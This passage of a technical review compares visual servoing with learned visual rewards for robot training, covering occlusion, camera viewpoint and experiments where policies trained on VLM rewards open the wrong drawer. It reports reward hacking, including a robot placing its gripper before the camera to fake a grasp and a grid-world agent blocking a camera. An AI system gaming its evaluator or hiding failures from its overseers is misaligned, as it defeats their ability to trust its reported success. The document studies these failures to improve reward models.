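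ROLL computes the reward from the object alone, excluding the robot arm, while the policy still sees the full image. The researchers first recorded 2,000 images of the robot moving at random with no objects on the table, and used them to train software that finds the robot's pixels. Subtracting the robot and the fixed background leaves only the object, which a second autoencoder compresses.

They tested both methods on five tasks, with six training runs for each, and measured how far the real object ended up from its goal. ROLL did much better on four, including the barrier tasks, where its policy moved the puck to the goal. On the fifth, opening a door, the two methods performed about equally. The door task may hide the problem because the arm often has to open the door before it can match its own position in the goal image. The researchers also plotted feature distance against the object's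 true distance from the goal. The object-only features followed the true distance much more closely in all five tasks, including the door.

Removing the arm's pixels can leave the object-only image nearly empty when the arm covers the puck. ROLL therefore adds a network with memory that infers the puck's position from earlier frames. In a test with 85% of the puck's pixels deleted, the average position error was about 1 cm with the full method, 2.2 cm without a training term that teaches the network to cope with missing pixels, and 3.1 cm without memory. When the researchers kept the memory but went back to features of the whole scene, the policy for one of the barrier tasks learned nothing.

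### Servoing with learned features

Servo engineers have also adopted learned features, and their results are useful here because they usually report the camera's true pose. The most successful recent systems use the features only to match points. *ViT-VS* (Scherl, Thalhammer and colleagues, 2025) divides each image into a grid of 22 by 22 patches and computes a vector for each patch with DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on a large collection of unlabeled images. The system pairs patches in the current and goal images whose vectors are most alike, picks 24 pairs, and passes their pixel positions to the ordinary control law. The error is still a difference between point coordinates, so the geometry of the square applies to it.

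The simulated camera had to reach a pose 60 cm from a poster, from 500 starting poses that were off by 46 cm and 74 degrees on average. A run counted as converged when the velocities were near zero and the true position and rotation errors had fallen by more than 90%. Scherl and colleagues compared their results with published ones from the same simulated task, including controllers that reduce a difference between whole images or learned vectors:

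| What the controller compares | Converged | Converged with altered images | Final position error, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of every pixel | 9.8% | – | 0.00 mm |
| Vectors from an autoencoder | 33.6% | – | 0.01 mm |
| Vectors trained together with camera poses | 100% | 76.0% | 0.04 mm |
| Points matched by ORB, a hand-designed method | 98.6% | 58.4% | 3.3 mm |
| Points matched by DINOv2, no initial turn | 83.8% | 57.2% | 21.7 mm |
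| Points matched by DINOv2, with an initial turn | 100% | 76.6% | 18.6 mm |

The autoencoder row is the closest to the reward in Skew-Fit because the controller reduces a distance between compressed image vectors. It converges from only a third of the starting poses, but when it does, it gets the camera within a hundredth of a millimeter of the goal. Training the vectors together with camera poses, so that distance between vectors reflects distance between poses, raised convergence to 100%, although that method needs training on the particular scene. A feature distance can be very precise near the goal and still fail to lead the camera there from farther away, so good scores on images of finished tasks are weak evidence that a reward will lead a robot to finish them.

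The "initial turn" in the last row deals with large rotations. Before servoing starts, the system rotates the current image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, checks which version matches the goal best, and turns the camera accordingly. Scherl and colleagues added it because servoing could otherwise settle at an orientation wrong by a quarter or half turn, which they attribute to the way the network handles rotated images. The turn also shortened the camera's path from 2.34 times the ideal length to 1.21 times. Part of this reduction may come from less camera retreat, though the experiment doesn't separate that from the effect of avoiding wrong orientations. An initial turn that picks the right quarter leaves at most 45 degrees to correct, so for a square the camera backs away by at most 8%.

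A follow-up system, *ART-VS* (Scherl, Neuberger and colleagues, 2026), made the matching much more reliable. It starts by matching coarse patches across the whole image. Once the average distance between matched points has fallen by 80%, it cuts both images into tiles and matches patches only within corresponding tiles, at higher resolution. On the same poster task, with random changes in color, noise and missing areas, 95.4% of runs converged, compared with 76.6% for ViT-VS and 81.0% when the whole image was processed at full resolution.

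The timing of the switch matters because the system uses image error as its test of whether the camera is close enough. When Scherl and colleagues switched after a 70% reduction instead of 80%, the same part of the poster could still fall in different tiles in the two images, and the spread of final position errors grew about fourfold. In four of the 23 failed runs, the error had already fallen by more than 90% before bad matches made the camera drift away.

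On a real robot, the system used one reference picture of a bottle to grasp five other transparent bottles, and succeeded in 95 of 100 attempts. In three of the five failures, it chose the wrong initial turn because the bottles looked nearly the same from either end. Better features would help only if they could detect the small differences between the two ends. With shoes, which have an obvious front and back, 98 of 100 attempts succeeded, and neither of the two failures came from the initial turn.

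### From feature distance to a verdict on a video

The comparison with servoing is exact when the reward is the negative of a differentiable feature distance and the robot always moves in the direction that increases the reward fastest. In servoing, this method is called the transpose controller, v = −λLᵀe. Colotti and colleagues prove that it stops at the same poses as the usual control law. When the square is turned by 180 degrees, the robot also backs away without rotating under the transpose controller.

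Its speed is very different, though, because it multiplies by the weak effects of L, whereas the usual law divides by them. At 10 m from the square, it moves about 180 times more slowly than it does at 1 m, while the usual controller moves 55 times faster than it does at 1 m. The pseudo-inverse therefore causes the high speeds near singular configurations, and there is no reason to expect them from a reward. A robot following a reward would be more likely to stall, because the movement it needs barely changes the score.

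A reinforcement learning algorithm trained on the same feature distance corresponds only partly to the visual servoing case. Because it tries whole sequences of actions, it can find that a half turn brings the error to zero, while backing away never reduces the error below half its initial value. Early in training, backing away would still bring more benefit. From 1 m, backing up by 10 cm lowers the error by 4.5%, while turning by 10 degrees lowers it by 0.4%.

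Rewards based on CLIP, which compare an image with a sentence, also resemble visual servoing. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 equals 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them, so raising the cosine is the same as reducing a feature distance. The sentence's vector takes the place of the target features s*. But there may be no image that matches this vector exactly, so the robot may have no state with zero error, and the state with the smallest error may not be the one the sentence describes.

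The parallel with a VLM's score for a video is loose. Robometer's success probability is a single number, so its interaction matrix would have one row and a rank of at most 1. In a scene with many moving parts, most small changes of state leave such a score unchanged to first order everywhere, so a loss of rank no longer identifies special poses. The score for a given drawer position can also depend on the earlier frames. A researcher can still measure how strongly the score responds to the drawer and to the arm separately. In a simulator, they can slide the drawer from 0 to 54 mm with the arm frozen, then replay the arm's motion with the drawer fixed shut, and compare the two changes in score.

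## Objects out of view and evidence hidden from the camera

An image-based score can respond to an object, such as a drawer, only while the object is visible. In visual servoing, the camera may move so that the target leaves the frame. With a fixed reward camera, the robot's arm may block the view of the result. A servo controller that loses its target usually stops or fails noticeably, but a reward model keeps producing scores.

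### Losing the target on a short path

The error in pose-based servoing contains no image coordinates, so reducing it does nothing to keep the target inside the image.

Even a camera that only has to rotate in place can lose its target this way. Suppose the image is 640 pixels wide and 480 high, and the goal pose is the current one rotated by 160 degrees about the optical axis. One corner of the target starts 295 pixels to the right of the image center and 52 pixels above it, and must end 295 pixels to the left and 52 above. Both positions are inside the image, but as the camera rotates, the corner follows a circle with a radius of 300 pixels, and the top edge of the image is only 240 pixels from the center. The corner leaves the image after about 43 degrees of rotation and would return only after another 74. When it leaves, the pose error has fallen by 27%, as planned.

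If one corner of a four-corner target leaves the view, software can still estimate the pose from the other three, although three points can fit four different poses. With fewer than three, it can't produce a usable pose estimate, so the controller has no error to reduce. In *An Asymptotically Stable Switched System Visual Controller for Eye in Hand Robots*, Gans and Hutchinson (2003) simulated a 160-degree turn with the points far from the image center. Pose-based servoing moved the camera smoothly until the points left its view.

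Image-based servoing would keep the corner in view because it moves the corner across the image in a straight line from start to goal, and a straight line between two points in a rectangle stays inside it. But the image error doesn't restrict the camera's path, and in a turn this large the camera first backs away. In Gans and Hutchinson's simulation, it retreated by almost three meters, which is probably out of reach for many robots. They add that a long retreat can put the camera out of focus. They proposed switching between the two methods whenever one is about to fail.

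The protection also depends on the corners moving in straight lines. If the controller uses the interaction matrix of the goal pose, or a bad depth estimate, the corners can follow curves and leave the image.

Chaumette and colleagues describe a version of pose-based servoing whose error includes the object's position relative to the camera, instead of the camera's position relative to the goal. With this error, one chosen point on the object follows a straight line in the image and stays in view. But the camera no longer travels in a straight line, and the object's other points can still leave the frame.

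### Scores without evidence

A servo controller needs particular measurements. If the tracking software can't find a corner, two entries of s are missing, and the software can stop the robot. The tracker may instead pick up a similar corner on another drawer and continue, but a robot that loses its target usually stops or visibly goes wrong.

A visual reward model needs only images to return a score. Robometer takes eight frames and returns a success probability whether the drawer is in plain view, behind the arm or outside the frame. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-level scale that runs from no success to perfect completion and has no level for an outcome that the video doesn't show. The correspondence with servoing is only partial because, although both methods can lose the evidence, only the servo controller has a built-in way to detect the loss.

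Robometer assigns probabilities to ten progress steps, which could in principle reveal some uncertainty, but its score keeps only the average progress. If the network puts half the probability on the lowest step and half on the highest, the score is 0.5, the same as when it concentrates the probability around the halfway point.

Earlier frames help when the arm covers an object briefly. Robometer's last score can draw on all eight frames, much as ROLL's memory network infers the position of a covered puck. But earlier frames can't show whether the gripper slipped after the arm blocked the view.

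A policy can gain by blocking the camera's view if the reward model scores a blocked view higher than the policy's average attempt in plain view. Suppose a reward model gives 0.85 to an open drawer, 0.10 to a closed one, and 0.40 to an attempt that ends with the arm in front of the drawer. A policy that opens the drawer in one attempt out of five averages 0.25 in plain view, but could average 0.40 by blocking the view every time. Blocking no longer raises the average once the policy succeeds in more than 40% of its attempts, so the incentive to block is greatest early in training or on tasks that the robot can barely do.

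The score of 0.40 may be accurate at first, if 40% of the training recordings with a blocked ending were successes. Once a policy starts blocking the view and leaving the drawer shut, that estimate becomes much too high, but a reward model that stays fixed while the policy trains will keep giving it.

### A gripper in front of an object

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that learned to appear successful to the people judging it. OpenAI and DeepMind developed a method for training agents without a hand-written reward. A person watches two short video clips of the agent and picks the one closer to the desired behavior. Software fits a reward function to these choices, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to increase that reward. As training continues, the person compares new pairs of clips for which the software's predictions are least certain. A simulated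 agent learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time.

One robot trained this way was supposed to grasp items, but it learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the item so that it only appeared to be grasping the item. OpenAI does not report how often this happened or how many comparisons the judges made.

Perspective projection explains why this can work. Put the camera at the origin, the object at (0.10, 0.05, 1.0) and the gripper at (0.07, 0.035, 0.7), all in meters. Dividing by depth gives

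- object: x = 0.10/1.0 = 0.10 and y = 0.05/1.0 = 0.05
- gripper: x = 0.07/0.7 = 0.10 and y = 0.035/0.7 = 0.05

With a focal length of 600 pixels, two points 30 cm apart on the same line of sight both appear 60 pixels from the image center along one image axis and 30 pixels along the other. Any other point on that line would have the same image coordinates.

A camera is much more sensitive to sideways motion than to motion along the line of sight. Moving the gripper 1 cm sideways shifts its image by about 9 pixels, while moving it 1 cm along the line of sight leaves the center of its image in place and changes the apparent width of an 80 mm gripper by about one pixel. For a single point, the correspondence with servoing is exact, because the interaction matrix also gives zero image motion when the point moves along its line of sight. The point's image stays fixed however far the point moves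 along that line, whereas at many singular configurations only small motions go undetected.

The image does contain some evidence of the gap, because the gripper looks smaller the farther it is from the camera. An 80 mm gripper appears 69 pixels wide at 0.7 m but would be 48 pixels wide next to the object. Shadows may also fall in the wrong place, and the object won't move when the gripper lifts. The illusion depends heavily on the camera's position. Moving the camera 10 cm to the side would separate the gripper and the object by about 26 pixels, which is one reason to use extra cameras.

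OpenAI solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for the judges to estimate depth. The original image evidently gave them too few depth cues. The reward function may have reproduced their choices faithfully, since a network trained to predict people's choices should favor an apparent grasp if they do.

These judges were human, so the case doesn't measure how often a VLM mistakes an apparent grasp for a real one. If an image contains no evidence of depth, a VLM can do no better than a person, since both have the same pixels to work from. If there is some evidence, such as a shadow or an oversized gripper, a VLM may use it better or worse than people do, and only tests on VLMs can show which. OpenAI's judges also kept comparing new clips throughout training, so they could learn to recognize and reject apparent grasps. A VLM with fixed weights would keep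 giving identical apparent grasps the same score.

### How the camera's position changes the score

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that reward models often score the same behavior differently when it is filmed from different angles. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MVR*, filmed a simulated humanoid from the front, the back and both sides, and used a pretrained model to score how well each video matched a task description. Frontal views often scored higher because the body was easier to see, regardless of how well the humanoid moved. With a fixed reward camera, a humanoid might therefore score higher just by turning to face it.

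In *AnyviewMeter*, Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in robot arms. In one of their examples, a cube stacked on another can look much like a cube behind it. Suppose the cubes have 40 mm sides and the camera points 20 degrees below horizontal. The center of a cube on the table about 110 mm behind the first is then on the same line of sight as the center of a stacked cube. From a meter away, the cube behind looks only about 10% smaller than the stacked one would, and the front cube hides the bottom edge where it touches the table.

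They first tested the original Robometer on a simulated task in which an arm picks up a cube. Over 30 recorded attempts, its predictions from the best camera had a correlation of 0.788. Averaging them with predictions from the worst camera reduced the correlation to 0.434, and averaging all five cameras gave 0.501. A second camera can make a score worse because a plain average gives a bad view as much weight as a good one. Giving more weight to cameras with better visibility didn't reliably help either. On a task where the robot inserts a peg, visibility weighting gave a correlation of 0.646, compared with 0.743 for equal weights.

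Tu and colleagues then fine-tuned Robometer separately for each of four tasks, using cameras up to 90 degrees to either side of the scene. They tested it from angles inside and far outside that range. The table gives the average error in progress, which runs from 0 to 1, for predictions from a single camera:

| Simulated task | Original, inside the range | Original, far outside | Fine-tuned, inside the range | Fine-tuned, far outside |
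|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Push a cube | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Stack cubes | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Insert a peg | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The original model's errors are large everywhere, and the group averages don't show how individual cameras differ. Fine-tuning helped on all four tasks, but for pushing and peg insertion the error was about twice as large outside the familiar range as inside it. Picking and stacking show no such increase. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences in the table mean little.

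Another of their measurements comes closest to isolating the camera's effect. They filmed the same state of the cube-picking task from different cameras and calculated how much the predictions varied. For the fine-tuned model, the standard deviation was between 0.041 and 0.057, depending on the group of cameras. Supplying the direction of the camera's line of sight for each part of the image reduced it to between 0.034 and 0.048. These directions indicate where a gripper could be, but they can't restore a part of the scene that the arm has covered.

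Evidence on wrist-mounted cameras is mixed. *ROVER* (2025) tested methods for estimating progress from robot videos and found that all of them did better with the wrist view than with fixed cameras to the left and right of the robot, probably because the object or gripper was sometimes out of their view. On a real robot, though, Tu and colleagues found almost no difference, with an average error of 0.107 for the wrist camera and 0.104 for the fixed one. They had fine-tuned their model on both cameras, which may have removed any disadvantage of the fixed view. Their real-robot recordings contained no failed attempts, so the result doesn't show which camera reveals failures better.

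A wrist camera also gives the policy more influence over its own score, because any arm motion changes what is in the frame. The robot can point the camera away from a failed result by moving its hand, whereas it can block a fixed camera's view only by moving something in front of it. Visual servoing systems also use wrist cameras, but their controllers move the camera to reduce an error relative to a known goal view, so pointing it away would normally make the error larger or impossible to compute.

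*PROGRESSLM* (2026), which examined how VLMs estimate progress by comparing a scene with a demonstration, reports less discouraging results. In its examples, filming the demonstration from a different viewpoint made the estimates less certain, but the model could still match the scene to the right stage of the task. These examples involve ordinary changes of viewpoint, so they don't show what happens when a robot can search thousands of attempts for a view that raises its score.

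Larger benchmarks rarely isolate the effect of the camera. RoboReward's benchmark mixes external and robot-mounted cameras across 14 types of robot. On its five-level scale, GPT-5 had an average error of 0.283 on one group of recordings and 1.366 on another. Lee and colleagues describe such variation as differences across robots, scenes and viewpoints, but the figures don't show how much each contributes.

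Google DeepMind's published results leave the same question open. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) lists occlusion, where one object hides another, among the difficulties in detecting success. The model can combine an overhead view with a wrist view, for example to check whether a pen is in its holder. But the single-view and multi-view tests use different examples, so comparing their scores can't establish how much the extra view helps. A newer model, presented in July in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), assigns video frames to one of five levels of progress with 57.4% accuracy. Random guessing among five equally common levels would give 20%. The announcement doesn't break the result down by camera or by how much of the task is visible.

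### Policies that block the camera

No published experiment appears to show a policy learning to hide evidence from a VLM reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest result, from an agent trained in a simple grid world containing blocks and a camera. The agent was supposed to score with one block, but ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to obstruct the camera and then score twice.

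Blocking the camera gave the agent no reward by itself and helped only because a second score followed. Ordinary reinforcement learning can find such plans because it adds up rewards over many steps. When Farquhar and colleagues trained an agent to consider only the immediate reward and an overseer's rating of how useful each action would be later, it didn't learn this plan. Their method doesn't help when a single action earns an undeserved reward, which could happen if an arm moves in front of a drawer and the reward model scores the next picture highly.

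The grid world also differs from a robot with a VLM reward because its designers wrote the reward rule, and under that rule blocking the camera was certain to be rewarded. With a VLM, a blocked view might score higher or lower than a visible failure. The comparison with a servo loop that loses its target is also only suggestive, since pose-based servoing loses feature points from view as a side effect of the path it takes, whereas a policy could learn to hide the result because hiding it raises the reward.

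Luo, Xu and colleagues trained policies against VLM rewards in *CriticHack*, and training made the policies open the wrong drawer more often. They used the simulator's record of joints and contacts to sort attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures. These categories can't show whether training also made policies block the camera more often, because an attempt that left both drawers alone and ended with the arm blocking the camera would count as an "other failure".

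## What robot policies learned when trained on visual rewards

A policy that exploits a visual reward is easy to detect if it never completes the task, because its success rate stays at zero while its reward climbs. If the policy also gets better at the task, the rising success rate hides the exploitation. Experiments from 2026 include examples of both cases.

### High reward, no success

In five training runs, the nut-assembly policy from *From Demonstrations to Rewards* never learned to put the nut over the peg, although its reward from an off-the-shelf VLM kept rising. The VLM often classified the task as successful while the robot was still picking up the nut, and it also missed some finished assemblies. Such rewards do little to train a policy to carry the nut to the peg, since lifting the nut is already rewarded and finishing may not be.

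A VLM can hinder policy learning even when most of its judgments are correct. In a second simulated task, a robot had to pick up a can and put it in a bin. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* tested the VLM on clips from three expert demonstrations, each clip starting at the first frame and ending a little later than the one before. The VLM accepted all the clips in which the task was complete, but also 26.1% of the clips in which it wasn't, and a policy trained on its rewards struggled to learn the task. With a reworded instruction, the VLM accepted none of the unfinished clips and only 68.8% of the finished ones, yet the paper reports much better learning. In this comparison, accepting failures did more harm than overlooking successes. The VLM also gave frequent false positives when a real robot arm had to put a lid on a pot, and the resulting policy was much weaker than one trained on ground-truth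 rewards.

A low success rate alone doesn't prove reward hacking. The researchers tried several visual rewards, including RoboReward, on four simulated tasks, and most produced almost no successes. But even policies trained on ground-truth rewards peaked at success rates of about 60% to 80%, so the training setup was hard, and some policies may have learned nothing. The nut-assembly runs are stronger evidence of reward hacking because the researchers tracked both the VLM's reward and true success, and only the reward rose.

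### Human and VLM rewards on a real robot

Lee and colleagues compared rewards from a person with those from two VLMs on a real robot arm. They started with a diffusion policy that had already learned many household tasks from demonstrations. A diffusion policy refines random noise into an action over several steps. They kept the policy fixed and used reinforcement learning only to learn which noise to feed into it.

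The robot had to put a toy monkey on a yellow towel in one task and pull out a drawer in the other. Training lasted 6,000 steps per task, which allows about 86 attempts of the full 70 steps. At the end of each attempt, the person gave 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, while each VLM gave a score from 1 to 5. The table shows success rates over 20 trials:

| Source of the reward | Monkey on towel | Drawer |
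|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Visual rewards can teach a robot, since training with RoboReward raised successes on the drawer task from 2 out of 20 to 16. On the monkey task, the robot succeeded 15 times after training on a person's rewards and 10 times after training on RoboReward's, a gap that could be due to chance. It succeeded only 2 times with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built for robotics, and chance is less likely to explain the gap between that result and RoboReward's.

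Lee and colleagues describe three videos that the Google model scored incorrectly. In the first, the gripper missed the handle and dropped to the side, and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave it 5 out of 5. In the second, the robot pulled the drawer open, and the model gave it a 2. In the third, the robot carried the monkey over the towel without clearly putting it down, and the model gave it a 5. When the researchers asked the model to describe the videos, it named the objects correctly. But it described the fingers closing around the handle and pulling in the first video, and its description of the second ended with the gripper about to grasp.

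The monkey may be another case of the depth ambiguity that made a gripper in front of an object look like it was grasping it. A toy above a towel can appear at the same position in the image as a toy resting on it. Lee and colleagues call the monkey "obviously hovering" in one place and the final frame ambiguous in another, so it is unclear whether the image lacked the evidence or the model failed to use it.

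They don't report how often such mistakes happened during training or how the weaker policies failed. The policy that reached only 10% may have learned to exploit false positives, or its rewards may have been too noisy for it to learn anything.

The form of the reward also matters. In simulation, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a VLM on ground-truth labels from three tasks to predict either success or progress. Policies trained on predicted progress learned nearly as well as policies trained on true success, and continuous and five-level progress scores worked about equally well. Policies trained on binary predictions of success did significantly worse.

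### When the reward model also ends the attempt

Liang and colleagues used the reward model to determine when an attempt had succeeded and should end, so a person only had to reset the scene. They started from π0, a general-purpose robot policy, which succeeded in 20% of trials on their task. After 10,000 training steps, which took at most 45 minutes, it succeeded in 85% of trials when trained with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward-4B, the smaller of the two RoboReward models.

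The gap between policies trained with Robometer and those trained with RoboReward-4B is attributed to false positives. RoboReward-4B frequently gave its top score for unrelated behavior, such as picking up the wrong object. That score also ended the attempt, so the arm had no chance to correct itself, and training made the same mistake more likely in later attempts. In a two-stage task, a reported success moved the robot on to the next stage. The policy's success rate on this task reached 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward-4B.

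Servo controllers share part of this weakness. They use the image error both to guide the camera and to determine when to stop, so a run ends at a wrong pose if the error is zero there. The failure leaves the controller unchanged, whereas a false positive during training changes the policy.

Liang and colleagues report that training with Robometer taught the policy to avoid errors that π0 had made, including moving the wrong object. Robometer may have solved the wrong-object problem on their tasks, but the 85% success rate doesn't show how many of the remaining failures involved the wrong object, or whether such failures would be more common in scenes where the objects are harder to tell apart.

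### More successes and more wrong drawers

In their simulated drawer task, Luo and colleagues counted an attempt as a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer fell short of the required 54 mm and the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm beyond its starting position. In most of the other failures, the robot made little progress with any drawer.

The starting policy had learned from 167 demonstrations, without any learned reward. Luo and colleagues tried it in 12 drawer layouts and picked one of moderate difficulty, where it succeeded in three of eight attempts. They tested every policy on the same 512 random seeds, which are numbers that determine the random parts of an attempt. The starting policy had 88 successes (17.2%), 72 wrong-object failures (14.1%) and 352 other failures.

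Unlike Lee and colleagues, the researchers changed the policy itself, adjusting all 252 million parameters of the network that refines noise into actions. Five training runs used Robometer's success probability as the reward. Five control runs used the true opening of the middle drawer instead, with the same starting policy, layout, algorithm and number of attempts. They later added three runs with RoboReward-8B and three with the reward that Liang and colleagues recommend for Robometer, which applies a penalty for each step until the model detects success.

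The table gives the changes in percentage points. The last column counts every attempt that opened the upper drawer by more than 20 mm, whether or not the middle drawer also opened.

| Reward during training | Success | Wrong-object failures | Upper drawer opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| True drawer opening | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |
| Robometer, success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
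| Robometer, recommended reward | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |

With Robometer's success probability as the reward, the success rate rose from 17% to 27%, but wrong-object failures also rose, from 14% to 25%. The trained policy failed on the wrong drawer almost as often as it succeeded on the right one, yet someone who checked only the success rate would conclude that training had worked. The 95% intervals extend about 3 to 5 points to either side of these rates.

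The difference between the rewards is unlikely to be due to chance. Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison on a second machine with three more runs per reward. Wrong-object failures rose by at least 7.4 points in all eight Robometer runs and by no more than 4.1 points in any of the eight control runs. In the original ten runs, the gap stayed between 8 and 11 points for every threshold from 5 to 50 mm, so the result depends little on exactly how the failure is defined. The policies trained on Robometer had also moved about as far from the starting policy as the control policies had, so heavier training doesn't explain the extra failures.

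Over the eight Robometer runs, the success rate rose by 10.0 points, but about half of that gain came from attempts that also opened the upper drawer. In the control runs, such attempts accounted for about a quarter of the gain. The control reward measures only the middle drawer, so it did not penalize opening the upper one, yet the control policies opened it much less often than the Robometer policies did.

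Robometer would have ranked the policies in the wrong order. Its average score rose by 0.137 for the policies trained on it and by only 0.062 for the control policies, which succeeded more often and had fewer wrong-object failures.

A servo tracker that locks onto the upper handle similarly leads the camera to the wrong drawer. In both cases, the image shows real progress, but on the wrong object. But the tracker's mistake can be a single mismatch between similar corners, while training on Robometer made the wrong choice more common across hundreds of different attempts.

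The results for RoboReward-8B don't necessarily conflict with the real-robot trials, where the same model helped a policy learn to open a drawer in 80% of attempts. The drawer box in those trials had a single handle, so the robot couldn't open the wrong drawer. A reward model that detects that a drawer is opening, but not which one, would do well in that scene but badly with a three-drawer cabinet.

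Robometer's recommended reward has a further weakness because it penalizes each step. Luo and colleagues checked its stopping rule on 4,464 recorded attempts from a separate drawer experiment. The rule accepted 89% of the wrong-object failures, on average at step 236 of 300, but only 73% of the successes, on average at step 295. A policy could therefore avoid nearly 60 steps of penalty by opening the wrong drawer, perhaps because the upper drawer is already partly open. Their version of the reward differs from the original because they calculated the reward each attempt would have received if it had stopped, but let the simulated robot continue for all 300 steps.

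### Where the new failures came from

A repeat of the experiment used a second starting policy in another drawer layout. Its earlier training had included both RoboReward-8B and Robometer, and it began with 23.0% successes and 16.6% wrong-object failures. Five training runs on Robometer raised success by 8.4 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. Three runs on the true drawer opening raised success by 13.3 points and lowered wrong-object failures by 1.6, though that drop is within the margin of error.

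Every policy ran on the same 512 seeds, so each attempt can be compared before and after training. Across the five Robometer runs, 302 attempts went from other failures to successes, and 189 went from other failures to wrong-object failures. Only 45 went from success to wrong-object failure, and 50 went the other way. The policies had mostly learned to open drawers where they previously accomplished little, rather than swapping the right drawer for the wrong one. This fits the explanation that training favors any outcome that scores above the attempts it replaces.

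Stopping training earlier would not have avoided the problem, because wrong-object failures had increased along with successes at every checkpoint. After 10 of the 40 rounds, success was up by 1.1 points and wrong-object failures by 0.7. After 20 rounds, the increases were 3.1 and 2.0 points.

### When success falls

Training on a flawed reward can also reduce success, and the same researchers produced this more familiar result by giving the policy fewer options. They froze the diffusion policy and trained only a selector, which chose one of 24 fixed noise sequences to feed into it. All drawer attempts started from the same scene. Adding up the test attempts from five runs on Robometer and five control runs gives these totals:

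| Selector | Successes out of 224 | Wrong-object failures out of 224 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43 | 41 |
| Trained on Robometer | 15 | 187 |
| Trained on task completion | 173 | 10 |

The control runs show that the 24 sequences included good ways to open the middle drawer. Training on Robometer instead converged on sequences that opened the upper drawer, while the average score rose from between 0.30 and 0.41 to between 0.71 and 0.81. Anyone measuring success would have noticed this failure at once. Although the full training runs produced far fewer wrong-object failures, they are more worrying because success and failure increased together, which makes the failures harder to notice.

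Luo and colleagues also trained selectors on LIV, a model that compares the final image with the instruction, much like the CLIP rewards. The instruction was to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, and the scene also contained a decoy cube that the instruction didn't name. When the decoy was blue, training on LIV reduced successes from 81 to 16 out of 256 attempts and raised wrong-object stacks from 72 to 177. Selectors trained on true success reached 226 successes, but their LIV scores fell in all four runs. Higher LIV scores therefore went with worse task performance, even though the two cubes had plainly different colors.

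Of the 20 selector runs on visual rewards, 11 clearly increased wrong-object failures in at least one version of the scene. The selectors trained on LIV showed no clear increase in wrong-object stacks when the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, and none of the six drawer runs on LIV showed a clear increase either.

### One reward, three arrangements of cubes

In the stacking task, the outcome can also depend heavily on how the scene is arranged. For these runs, Luo and colleagues again trained the whole action-refining network. An attempt counts as a success if the target cube ends within 6 mm of its proper position on the block, nearly level, and stays there without the gripper touching it. If the decoy meets the same standard and the target doesn't, the attempt is a wrong-object failure.

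The starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the target and half the decoy. It therefore had no reason to prefer the target, and it mostly chose a cube by its position on the table. The researchers set up three arrangements and trained three policies on Robometer in each:

| Target's position | Decoy | Wrong-object stacks before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
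| First | Nearly the same red | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Nearly the same red | 18% | 0% |
| First | Nearly the same red or blue | 18% | 0% |

By the end of training, control runs rewarded for true success produced no wrong-object stacks in any arrangement. With Robometer, the success rate rose to 88% in the second arrangement and 84% in the third.

The first two arrangements differ only in that the cubes are swapped. Robometer gave higher scores for stacking the cube from the second position, whichever red it was, so training pushed the policy toward that position. The target was there in the second arrangement, so a researcher who tested only that arrangement would probably have concluded, wrongly, that Robometer could tell the two reds apart.

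The third arrangement worked for a different reason. Robometer could distinguish a blue cube from a red one and scored stacks of the blue decoy low. The policy chose much the same position with either decoy, so avoiding the blue cube also led it away from the near-red one. The success therefore depended on having blue decoys in the training scenes, and doesn't show that Robometer had become better at distinguishing similar reds.

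Luo and colleagues wrote down a prediction for each of the three arrangements before training, and all three were correct. This makes their explanation more convincing than one fitted to the results afterward, though three arrangements of two cubes are a small test.

This resembles the tilted plate case in visual servoing, where the same control law can bring the camera to the right view or to a nearly identical wrong one, depending on the camera's starting pose. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the camera's destination depends on the geometry of its path, while the cube the policy ends up stacking depends on which available behaviors the reward model scores highest.

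### The same policies on a physical robot

To test whether the policies behaved the same way outside the simulator, Luo and colleagues built a full-scale copy of the drawer scene and ran the policies on a Franka Research 3 arm without further training. A trial counted as a success if the middle drawer opened at least 6 cm. If it didn't, and the upper drawer moved more than 2 cm beyond its marked starting position, the trial counted as a wrong-object failure.

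The experiment had 120 rounds. Each round included one trial each of the starting policy, a policy trained on Robometer's reward, and a policy trained on the true drawer opening, in random order. For each reward, the policies came from three training runs, with 40 trials per run.

| Policy | Successes out of 120 | Wrong-object failures out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13 | 10 |
| Trained on Robometer | 21 | 29 |
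| Trained on true drawer opening | 24 | 12 |

The policies trained on Robometer failed on the wrong drawer more often than they succeeded. Their rate of wrong-object failures was 14.2 percentage points higher than that of the control policies, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. The researchers chose this comparison before the first trial. The difference was consistent across runs, with 9 to 11 wrong-object failures in 40 trials for each Robometer run and 3 to 5 for each control run.

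Successes rose from 13 to 21, a gain of 6.7 points, but the interval extends about 9 points to either side and so includes no change. On the robot, the evidence that training on Robometer made the policy open the wrong drawer more often is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made the policy better at the task. In an earlier test with the second starting policy, wrong-object failures also rose, from 9 to 15 in 40 trials, but the test was too small to be conclusive.

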